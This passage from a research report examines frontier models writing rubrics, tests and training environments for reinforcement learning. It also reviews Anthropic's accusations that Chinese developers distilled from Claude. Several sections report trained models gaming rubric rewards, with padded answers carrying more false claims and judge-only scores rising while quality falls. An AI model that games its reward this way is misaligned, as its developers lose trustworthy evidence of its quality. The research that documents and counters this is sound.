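Better judging doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it marked by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

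| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers had become much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly. An author model can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false statement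 a model might make.

The rubrics that doctors wrote for HealthBench have a similar problem, since 76.1% of their weight also rewards answers for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so the explanation remains untested. Answers do not always get longer, though. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the average validation answer became a third shorter. Their prompts gave explicit instructions about format and style, which may leave less room for padding.

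### When every answer meets the criteria

A criterion that every attempt in a group meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every attempt in a group.

The remaining criteria can then have far too much influence. Suppose that eight attempts at the bicarbonate question all meet the first three criteria in the table, and four of them also note that the acidosis is severe. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. If the two groups had differed only on the dose, the rewards would have been 1.0 and 0.67, but the advantages would have been the same. When only one criterion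 separates the attempts, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight, so an optional remark affects training as strongly as a safe dose.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied what happens when training continues in this state. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, mark Qwen's answers to other questions. On HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On a set of science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then Qwen was earning at least 94% of the available reward on its training rubrics in both subjects. One cause may be that many rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized", so a single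 habit, like opening with a tidy summary, raises the reward on almost every prompt.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, dropping the same ones for every attempt at a prompt so that the rewards stay comparable. With half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on HealthBench-Hard and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on the science questions. The peak scores hardly changed, however, so a developer that stopped training at the right moment would have gained nearly as much.

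Finding that moment normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs none. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

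### Revising rubrics during training

Another response to worn-out criteria is to write new ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) does this with a pool of existing answers. A model scores the answers, compares the best two, and adds criteria that capture the difference between them, so the rubric can still separate good answers from very good ones.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps revising the rubrics while the model trains. GPT-OSS-120B scores each attempt and writes a short diagnosis that notes any sign of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 summarises the diagnoses, looks up similar problems from earlier in the run, and edits the rubric. It can tighten a criterion that the model is exploiting, or replace one that the model has mastered with a harder one.

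They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the result both with training on Gunjal and colleagues' fixed rubrics and with the best competing method on each benchmark. IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues | Best competing method | Revised rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35.0% | 37.6% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
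| HealthBench | 22.7% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| IFBench | 28.2% | – | 35.0% | 37.2% |

The revisions require the frontier model throughout training, so the developer loses the advantage of writing each rubric only once. In a version with one rubric shared by all prompts, GPT-5.1 used about 370,000 tokens per step, or nearly 150 million over 400 steps. The revisions ran alongside training and lengthened it by only about 5%. GPT-4o could replace GPT-5.1 with little loss. With separate rubrics for each prompt, the switch lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond by half a point and raised the score on a writing benchmark by 1.3 points.

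Wu and colleagues froze the shared rubric in its final form and trained a new model on it from the start. This preserved most of the gain from revising the rubric. The new model scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41.2% with continuous revision and 38.9% with the initial rubric. A developer could therefore pay for the revisions once and reuse the final rubric.

Fan and Yoon got the opposite result with a different system, *MetaRubric*. Between stages of training, it rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the model often fails. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a panel of stronger models and a separate check confirms that the requirement is the same. By the end of training, it had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria,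 all of which doctors had written.

*MetaRubric* also changes how the judge gives credit. The judge scores each criterion three times, on whether the answer meets it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score is used, so an answer that never asks where the patient lives should get nothing for the location criterion, however good the judge's general impression of it.

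Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, *MetaRubric* raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, by between 6.0 and 20.4 points, depending on the model. Changing only the training algorithm often achieved almost as much. With Qwen3-8B, *MetaRubric* scored 76.8% and the DAPO algorithm 76.6%, against 70.0% for the ordinary method. On HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO slightly outscored *MetaRubric* with the smaller Qwen3-4B. The revisions appear to help on that benchmark, since freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.17 points. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered it by 1.22 points.

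When Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B on the final rubric, it scored 9.04% on HealthBench-Hard, against 13.02% for the full method. Ordinary training on the initial rubric scored 10.56%, so the final rubric was worse than the one it replaced. The final rubric's weights may have suited only the mistakes the first model made late in training. Each result comes from a single training run, and it remains unclear whether a revised rubric is useful for the next model.

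A developer can also train its own rubric writer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several such systems. In EvoLM, a frozen judge applies each rubric to pairs of the trained model's answers, and the rubric is rated higher the more clearly it separates the preferred answer from the other. Rubric-ARM trains the rubric writer and the judge together. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, it was the best competing method on IFBench, 2.2 points behind their own. A developer with a rubric writer this good would have less need for a frontier model.

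### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

The weights in a rubric express how important each criterion is, which differs from how well it separates the current attempts. Yazdani and colleagues borrow a solution from educational testing, where item response theory describes each exam question by its difficulty and its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones). For a rubric criterion, the formula is

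P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where z is the quality of the answer, b the criterion's difficulty, a its discrimination, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 1, an answer of quality 0 passes an easy criterion (b = −1) 84% of the time and a hard one (b = 1) 16% of the time. For an answer of quality 1, the chances are 98% and 50%. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, and learns from the judge's verdicts as training proceeds. The reward is the value of z that best fits the answer's whole pattern of passes and failures, combined with a mild assumption that extreme values are rare. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore earn different rewards.

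Qwen3.5-4B trained with the new method met 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% when trained with the usual weighted sum and about 71% before training. The gains were larger on hard criteria. The new method made almost no difference for two other models (−0.2 and +0.1 points). These scores count criteria met, so they don't measure whether the rubrics left out something important.

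The method is more clearly useful for saving money. At each training step, it can predict which criteria would reveal most about the current attempts and have the judge check only those. A model trained this way with half the criteria checked scored within 0.1 points of a model trained the ordinary way with all of them checked. When ordinary training used a random half of the criteria, the score fell by 2.3 points. Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge, and judging took longer than any other part of a training step, so checking half the criteria shortened each step by about a quarter.

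## How much a developer gains from a stronger author model

Frontier models can write usable tasks, software, tests and rubrics, at least after repair. How much a developer gains from this depends on what it would do otherwise. It could give the same work to its own model, to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) or to paid specialists. The gain is a counterfactual difference:

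gain = result with the frontier author − result with the best alternative author

A comparison between author models is fair only if the trained model, the training method and the budget stay the same. "Result" can mean the trained model's final score, or the money and staff time needed to reach a given score. A frontier author could save a developer a lot of labour without making the final model any better.

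### The price of the alternatives

A frontier model writes tasks for far less than specialists charge. Writing 10,000 tasks would cost $2–20 million at the $200–2,000 per task that several interviewees quoted to Barber and Denain, but $20,000–50,000 at the $2–5 per task reported for *AutoGym*. Barber and Denain also heard of rare software engineering tasks at $20,000 each, and two founders told them that buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much. SemiAnalysis puts an ordinary copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, while GPT-5.2 made rougher copies for $3.60 each.

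Using a frontier model to write tasks saves a developer no money over using an open-weight model, which also costs cents or a few dollars per task. A developer that switched to an open-weight model would lose something only if the resulting environments were worse.

A weaker author model will usually produce more failures, but it can still be cheaper if a program can detect them. Suppose a frontier model costs $4 per attempt and 80% of its environments work, while an open-weight model costs $0.50 per attempt and only 20% work. A working environment then costs $5 from the frontier model and $2.50 from the open-weight one. This reasoning holds for planted bugs, where running the tests shows whether the bug broke anything, but not where people have to find the faults. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people keep generating buggy website copies that are useless for training.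 If a stronger model leaves fewer hidden faults, much of its value may come from reducing the need for human inspection.

### How often the trained model reuses an environment

The case for a large gain starts from reuse. A model that imitates an answer learns from that one answer, but an environment can score any number of new attempts. In an illustrative sum with invented round numbers, the author model spends 200,000 tokens on a task. The trained model makes 16 attempts at it in each of five passes through the training set, at 30,000 tokens per attempt:

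16 × 5 × 30,000 = 2,400,000 tokens of practice

Each author token therefore supports 12 tokens of practice, and the ratio doubles if the developer uses the task again for its next model.

Published figures for both sides of this ratio vary widely. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports 2.3–2.9 million tokens per batch of 100 verified environments, or 23,000–29,000 per environment. The agents that sabotaged working installations for *CLI-Gym* used about 1.4 million tokens per task. For practice, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, repeated in five training runs, or 160 million tokens per task.

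| Author tokens per task | Practice per author token, illustrative sum | Practice per author token, assumptions of Erdil and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 96 | 6,400 |
| 200,000 | 12 | 800 |
| 1,400,000 | 1.7 | 114 |

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize use the same assumptions to reach the company's well-known estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task. They price tokens at $15 per million, then the API price of xAI's Grok 4, because a developer could have sold that computing power to customers. One run then costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. The attempt length was a forecast. Advanced tasks took about 100,000 tokens per attempt in August 2025, when they wrote, which would make the five-run total $480. A developer training a small model would also pay far less than $15 per million tokens.

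Even a small batch of environments can improve a model. Reinforcement learning on 100 environments from *Envs-FORGE* raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from 40.0% to 49.2% on a set of command-line tasks, and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The best competing recipe, with the same number of environments and a similar number of tokens, scored 2.4 and 1.3 points lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from training in 100 working environments, and a smaller part came from the better recipe.

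### What the cost of rollouts implies

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, gives the main argument that the gain is small. The trained model must still generate its own attempts, however carefully a developer writes and filters the prompts, and this accounts for most of the cost. Lambert therefore expected concern about distillation to fade as reinforcement learning grew. He doubts that distillation has been crucial to Chinese developers' training, and notes that their published research shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning.

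Lambert also calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that can't get enough chips can pay for a model running on someone else's. Building environments offers little of this benefit. In the illustrative calculation, the author model accounts for 200,000 of 2.6 million tokens, or about 8%, although each token from a large frontier model takes more computing than one from a small trained model.

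Erdil and colleagues also find that attempts account for most of the cost, and conclude that developers should spend more on environments. They argue that tasks and computing power are complementary, so poor tasks waste most of the money spent on attempts. They predicted that leading developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from cheap automatic generation. They have an interest in this conclusion because they sell hand-built environments, and the prices Barber and Denain heard were mostly lower.

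Using their figures, if practice costs $2,400 per task, replacing a $200 human-written task with a $5 model-written one saves $195. But if the cheaper task wastes 10% more of the practice, the developer loses $240, which is more than it saved. The same calculation supports using a frontier model rather than an open-weight one, because paying $5 instead of $0.50 for a task is worthwhile if it prevents as little as 0.2% of the practice from being wasted.

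The high cost of attempts means that the price of the author model hardly matters, not that the model itself is unimportant. The gain depends almost entirely on whether a stronger author writes better environments. The number of API calls is also a poor guide to that gain. Lambert regards 150,000 exchanges as very few for training a model on the answers, but at five calls per task they would be enough to draft 30,000 environments.

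### Unit tests from small models

Unit tests offer the best evidence that a small model can replace a strong author. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the training system runs every program on every test. The system rewards programs for passing the tests that came with the problem, and it rewards generated tests that the correct programs pass and the wrong ones fail.

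The reward for tests comes from a short calculation. Let c be the share of generated tests that are correct. A correct program passes those and fails the rest. A wrong program passes a correct test with probability x and a faulty test with probability y. On an average test, a correct program's lead over a wrong one is

μ = c(1 − x) − (1 − c)y

If μ is positive, correct programs will almost always pass more tests than wrong ones, given enough tests. The number of tests needed for a given reliability is proportional to 1/μ². If x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, an author whose tests are 90% correct has μ = 0.53, and one whose tests are 50% correct has μ = 0.25. The weaker author would need about four and a half times as many tests to be equally reliable. This assumes that errors are independent, though, and if every test misses the same bug, more tests won't help.

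CURE's training raised the share of correct tests from Qwen3-4B from 50.9% to 86.8% on LiveCodeBench problems. CURE then used the trained model's tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model more than three times its size. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved at writing programs, writing tests and picking the best of 16 programs about as much as it did with the tests supplied with the problems.

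The small test writer learned from the supplied tests, so it wasn't independent of them. It trained on 4,500 problems from CodeContests, whose tests wrongly rejected nearly half of the correct programs in a later sample. If the larger model's comparison run also used CodeContests, matching that run was a fairly undemanding standard.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to write programs and tests. Both start from the same weights, and the tester reads each program and tries to write tests that it fails. The coder earns reward for passing the tests. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests, and half is for tests harder than the ones the coder has failed before. The system saves the tests the coder fails and repeats them until it passes. It also runs every new test on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected output.

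One problem asks for every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, with no set listed twice. An early program from the coder could list the same set twice, yet passed all the tests that came with the problem. As training went on, the tester learned to write lists full of repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks after training on 9,688 problems. In self-play, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, and it couldn't see the programs while writing the tests.

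| Trained model | Before training | Dataset's own tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

All three sources of tests led to nearly the same result. *Code-A1* calls the dataset's own tests human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, and *CodeScaler* (2026) says GPT-4o wrote KodCode's solutions and tests. If so, the table compares GPT-4o's tests with tests by models a small fraction of its likely size, and the smaller models' tests worked about as well.

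Another experiment used fixed sets of tests and varied only their source. The 1.5-billion-parameter coder reached 56.2% with the dataset's tests, 55.4% with tests from a small model that had no special training, and 56.8% with tests from the Code-A1 tester. The small model's tests still produced more than four fifths of the improvement that the dataset's tests produced.

These results still depend partly on the stronger model, because the reference solutions that corrected the tester's mistakes during training would also come from GPT-4o. But the results do show that good tests are easy to produce once correct solutions exist, which fits the earlier finding that having a correct program matters more than which model writes the tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current frontier model might set a higher standard on harder problems.

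The developer's own model has a further advantage because it can respond to the coder's latest mistakes. When the tester couldn't see the programs, the smallest coder averaged 55.0% instead of 57.0%, which was below its score with the dataset's tests. But writing tests for each program meant producing about 1.8 million sets of tests over 111 training steps, with 256 problems per step, eight programs per problem and eight sets per program. A developer could buy that many from a frontier model, but it would have to buy them during training instead of all at once beforehand.

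### Models that set their own exercises

In the self-play runs, people or other models supplied the problems. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), a single model writes the problems too. It reads random fragments of existing code, invents programming problems based on them, and writes solutions and tests. The fragments provide variety that the model might not produce by itself.

A developer's own model may also be better at judging what it needs to practise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Trainee to Trainer* with a puzzle in which several characters must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. An ordinary program generated the puzzles and their best routes. Between rounds of training, a language model read a summary of the trained model's failures and chose the settings for the next 4,000 puzzles, such as the mix of grid sizes and the number of holes.

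The trained model was Qwen3-4B. It practised with two characters and then attempted puzzles with more.

| Who chose the settings | Valid solutions, 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice, never updated | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B as it was before training | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The current version of the trained model | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

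The untrained version at first assigned no puzzles to the four largest grid sizes, while the current version kept some practice at every size. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that training made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses. More information didn't always help the model, however. When they added a full description of the training algorithm to the prompt, the score with three characters fell from 51.7% to 38.8%, below the score with random settings.

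Chen and colleagues also say that their small model beat GPT and Gemini models at designing environments. However, the figures they give for those models appear to be scores for solving the puzzles. GPT-5.4, for example, solved 32.5% of the puzzles with three characters. The experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-5.4 would have chosen better settings than Qwen did if given the same list of failures.

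*Ask to Distill* (2026) compares a stronger question writer with a weaker one, but in a different kind of training called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempts and a teacher model guides the corrections, without a verifier. Before either was tuned to write questions, the teacher wrote more useful ones than the student on two of three coding benchmarks. Neither did as well as a student-sized model tuned with reinforcement learning to write questions suited to this student and teacher. Tuning the teacher too gave similar results, with no consistent advantage over the tuned student. Fitting the questions to the student therefore mattered more than the strength of the model writing them.

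### Experiments that change the author

The largest measured advantage for a frontier author comes from customer service tasks. *GRADUS* (Ping, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with software that already has tools, a database and company rules. For example, whether a customer can cancel a flight depends on cabin class, time since booking and insurance. The author model lists the conditions and consequences of each action, then combines them into harder tasks. One task might have the agent change a booking in a way that affects whether the customer can cancel it later.

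The author model also writes a reference solution and attempts the task itself. If the solution and the attempt leave the database in different states, the model works out whether the task or the attempt is at fault and revises that part. Simpler methods would discard the task. Because hard tasks fail most often on the first try, these methods end up with easy tasks.

Ping and colleagues ran the whole process with Claude Opus 4.5 and again with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They tested the trained models on new tasks from τ²-bench and from CAR-Bench, which simulates a voice assistant in a car. The scores are averages over six groups of tasks.

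| Trained model | Before training | Qwen3-235B as author | Claude Opus 4.5 as author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 69% | 80% |

Material written by Qwen, the open-weight author, produced about 60% of the improvement that Claude's did. The gap varied widely between tasks. The smaller trained model scored 71% on airline tasks with either author's material, but on telephone-company tasks it scored 92% with Claude's and 64% with Qwen's.

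These models learned by imitating the author model's successful attempts, so Claude's advantage may come from better tasks, better demonstrations, or both. For the 30-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, Ping and colleagues report headline scores of 89% with Claude and 76% with Qwen, but only the Claude version includes reinforcement learning. Without it, the Claude version scored 84%, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8.

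The method mattered at least as much as the author model. When Ping and colleagues had Claude write training material for the 8-billion-parameter model with three simpler methods, the trained model reached 45%, 51% and 59%. It reached 62% with material that Qwen3-235B wrote using the full method. A developer with a good pipeline and an open-weight author model could therefore do slightly better than one with Claude and an ordinary pipeline.

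Changing only a rubric's author makes much less difference. In Gunjal and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, which used no demonstrations, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score only 2.3 points higher than rubrics by Qwen-7B. A small model can also learn to write rubrics. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 19,000 rubrics from an open-weight Qwen model. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised pieces of writing to meet the small model's criteria, the results scored 0.864, compared with 0.849 for rubrics by Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model, and 0.838 for rubrics prepared by people. The test didn't involve training DeepSeek, so it shows that the criteria were useful for revising text but not that they would remain useful as a reward during training.

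Better rubrics still help. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared several rubric-writing methods by training three small models on 2,000 real user queries. Rubrics from its own method led to the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure.

Evidence on software worlds suggests that a stronger author model matters most for getting the world to work at all. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes a program that predicts how a small grid world behaves, and an agent uses the program to plan. When rewards were rare, weaker models often failed to write a usable program, and the agent earned almost no reward. In one of the worlds, two stronger models both succeeded and did about equally well. No language model was trained in these programs, but the same reasoning should apply to training environments. An imitation shop is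 useless for training if the checkout doesn't work, and once it works, a more capable author has less to add.

The threshold depends on the task. In *rStar-Coder* (2025), GPT-4o often failed to write valid new contest problems from existing ones, because it struggled to solve problems at that level. *COvolve* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4.1 wrote simpler environments than a newer model, although each model also wrote the programs that acted in its environments. A frontier author therefore probably matters most for the kinds of environment that open-weight models can't yet build. Open-weight models keep improving, so a developer that relies on a frontier author for one kind of environment may not need it for long.

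### Surpassing the author

A trained model can surpass its author model. The author model can write a program that checks answers it couldn't have found itself, as in He and colleagues' puzzles, and the trained model can keep improving by practising against that program. After reinforcement learning, Ping and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model averaged 86% across the six groups of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had written its training material, scored 81%. The smaller model had specialised in these airline, shop, telephone and car systems, so it surpassed Claude only on a narrow kind of work.

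A model trained by imitation can also surpass its author. The two models that learned from Qwen3-235B's material scored 62% and 69%, while Qwen3-235B itself scored 58%. They had copied only attempts that passed the checks, so they learned from the author's better work. Similarly, Lambert attributes Claude Sonnet's one-time lead over the larger Claude Opus largely to good distillation from Opus. The chance of surpassing the author is therefore a weaker reason to build environments, because training on filtered answers offers some of that chance too.

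### What developers have published

Several developers have described environment pipelines that don't depend on a rival's best model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for instance, used their own models to generate test inputs and to turn pull requests into tasks.

*Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues at IBM, 2026) used Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, to generate training data. The researchers built 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a food delivery company, with 343 tools in total. The pipeline looked up records in the service before Gemma wrote a request, so that requests referred only to accounts and products that existed. Gemma then carried out the request, and its tool calls became the reference for the reward. Most of the 13,517 training examples came from this process.

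Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained on the examples with reinforcement learning. Their scores on τ²-bench rose by 3.5 to 6.8 points. On multi-step tool calling, one gained 10.2 points, but two gained less than a point. An open-weight author model was therefore enough to produce real improvements. Without a comparison run using a frontier author model, nobody can tell whether the weak results came from Gemma's tasks or from the trained models.

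Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also reports using open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to write a set of programming problems and solutions. The latter added unit tests and corrected mistakes. Adding this and related material to the last part of a smaller Nemotron model's training raised its scores on three coding benchmarks by one to two points. However, Nvidia used the problems as training text and did not use the tests as a reward.

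These accounts show that developers can build environments without a frontier author, but they don't measure how much one would have added. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) comes close to a direct test. It trains agents to do machine learning research on 555 automatically generated tasks, with GPT-5 supplying attempts for them to imitate. When the open-weight Qwen3-32B supplied the attempts instead, the trained models still improved overall. But the researchers kept the same 555 tasks and left building tasks with an open-weight model for future work. Li and colleagues find that the field as a whole has similarly yet to establish how a model's ability depends on the number and kind of environments it practises in.

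A direct test would use one pipeline with several author models, from a small open-weight model to the best available, and train copies of the same model on each author's environments by reinforcement learning alone. It would need several training runs per author, because many of the reported differences are only a few points. If each author supplied the same number of working environments, the test would show whether a stronger author improves the final model. A second comparison, with the same budget for each author, including the hours people spend on repairs, would show how much labour a stronger author saves.

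## What rivals are reported to have built with frontier models

Almost everything publicly known about companies using a rival's model in this way comes from accusations by those rivals and the US government. Most concern answer distillation. A few sentences, all by Anthropic, describe building environments or something close to it, and Anthropic gives no count for any of that work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named the same three companies as well as Alibaba, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table shows what both reports cover on reinforcement learning environments and grading.

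| What Claude allegedly did | For which company | Closest use | All exchanges attributed to the company in that report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated tasks for reinforcement learning | Not named | Building environments | – |
| Graded answers against rubrics | DeepSeek | Judging attempts | Over 150,000 |
| Helped develop reinforcement learning environments | Alibaba | Building environments | Over 151 million |
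| Wrote tasks, provided solutions and implemented testing | Zhipu | Building environments, perhaps also supplying answers | Over 3.4 million |
| Reconstructed developers' working environments from transcripts | Xiaomi | Building environments, perhaps also supplying answers | Over 400,000 |

The last column counts everything the company allegedly did with Claude in the period covered, so the work in the first column could be a tiny part of that total.

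### Tasks and grades in the February report

In February, Anthropic gave two possible aims for the campaigns: to collect good answers for direct training, and to generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that reinforcement learning needs. The second aim covers at least the task-writing part of building environments, but Anthropic did not say which of the three companies had pursued it.

The report lists what each company targeted, but the lists don't show whether the companies wanted environments for practising these skills or answers to copy. Moonshot's list includes coding, data analysis and agents that operate a computer, and MiniMax's includes agentic coding and tool use. The report's one sample prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which looks more like a request for an answer than for a task.

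When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax expected better results from a stronger model, whatever it was using the results for.

Anthropic makes a more specific claim about DeepSeek, saying that it used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. Anthropic does not say who wrote the rubrics. If DeepSeek's staff or models wrote them, Claude built no part of the environment.

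The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are too few for Claude to have judged a very large training run. At one call per attempt, they would cover less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, and some of them were requests for reasoning or for reworded answers to politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek may have used Claude to grade a small run, compared Claude with its own judge, or collected verdicts for training a reward model. When DeepSeek collected such verdicts from its own DeepSeek-V3, it needed at least 264,000 comparisons, more than the total number of exchanges with Claude.

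### Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi

Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, to build internal software for developing models, and to advance its research on model architecture. Anthropic lists the environment work under activity "beyond distillation".

"Help develop" could mean that Claude wrote hundreds of thousands of tasks and tests, or that a few engineers used it as a coding assistant while building a system in which Alibaba's own Qwen models wrote the tasks. In the second case, Claude would have contributed a few thousand lines of code and written none of the tasks itself.

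Alibaba's researchers trained their own model to turn pull requests into working tasks, and in the *SWE-Universe* experiment it succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment is also public evidence that they have had Claude build environments, though only in a trial on 320 pull requests. Once Alibaba had its own model, it probably had little to gain from Claude, at least for this kind of task.

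Of the reported cases, Zhipu's comes closest to a complete environment. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote tasks, provided solutions, implemented testing, and scored and filtered training data. But Zhipu could equally have trained its GLM models to imitate the solutions, and "testing" might refer to tests of the training software. Anthropic says only that Zhipu "likely" used the results throughout its training pipeline.

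Anthropic also says that Zhipu's researchers used public datasets to develop capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises with a hidden string to find. It says they had another US company's leading model solve the challenges and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers.

Xiaomi allegedly saved coding sessions between its customers and its own MiMo models, then had Claude reconstruct the developers' environments from the transcripts. Anthropic does not describe the method, but a transcript contains much of the information needed. Suppose a customer asked MiMo to fix a program that misreads dates. The transcript would include the request, the files MiMo opened, the commands it ran and the error messages. An author model could fill in the missing files until the program ran, and another model could then attempt the same repair.

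Tasks of this kind would be as varied as the customers' work, which is hard to achieve when a model invents tasks from a list of topics. But unlike tasks based on real fixes, they might lack a working solution, because MiMo may have failed in the original session. Xiaomi would then need a way to show that the task is possible and to check attempts at it.

Anthropic says that Xiaomi used the replayed sessions to produce data for both imitation and reinforcement learning, but does not say which of the two the rebuilt environments were for. Xiaomi could have had MiMo practise in them, or run Claude in them and saved its successful attempts for MiMo to imitate. Claude also wrote both sides of simulated conversations between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of some answers.

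The September report also describes work on training systems other than answer distillation and environment-building. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write the software for its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. The report's account of Moonshot and DeepSeek focuses on saved replies and reasoning, and does not mention tasks, tests or rubrics.

### What the totals leave out

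Anthropic's largest figure is the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. It says this campaign targeted Claude's reasoning transcripts, which Alibaba turned into examples for its Qwen models to imitate, so the figure is not evidence of environment-building. The report doesn't make clear whether the total includes the exchanges in which Claude helped with environments.

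*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports an earlier figure from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. This overlaps with the count above from the start of May to 5 June, so the two figures can't be added. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled, or Anthropic later attributed more of the traffic to Alibaba.

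Anthropic's figures for Zhipu give a rough upper limit on how many exchanges the company used to write tasks and tests. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says most of them were used to clean outputs collected for distillation. It attributes 3.4 million to the company over 17 days in June and July. If the ten days fall within the 17 and "most" means at least half, no more than about 1.9 million exchanges remain for everything else, including judging, scoring, filtering and writing tasks. The number used for tasks and tests could be orders of magnitude smaller.

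Even a reliable share would be hard to interpret, because the number of exchanges per environment varies so much. Take 50,000 as an example of "tens of thousands" of tasks:

| Way of building 50,000 environments | Exchanges per environment | Total | Share of the 16 million reported in February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few drafts and repairs | 5 | 250,000 | 1.6% |
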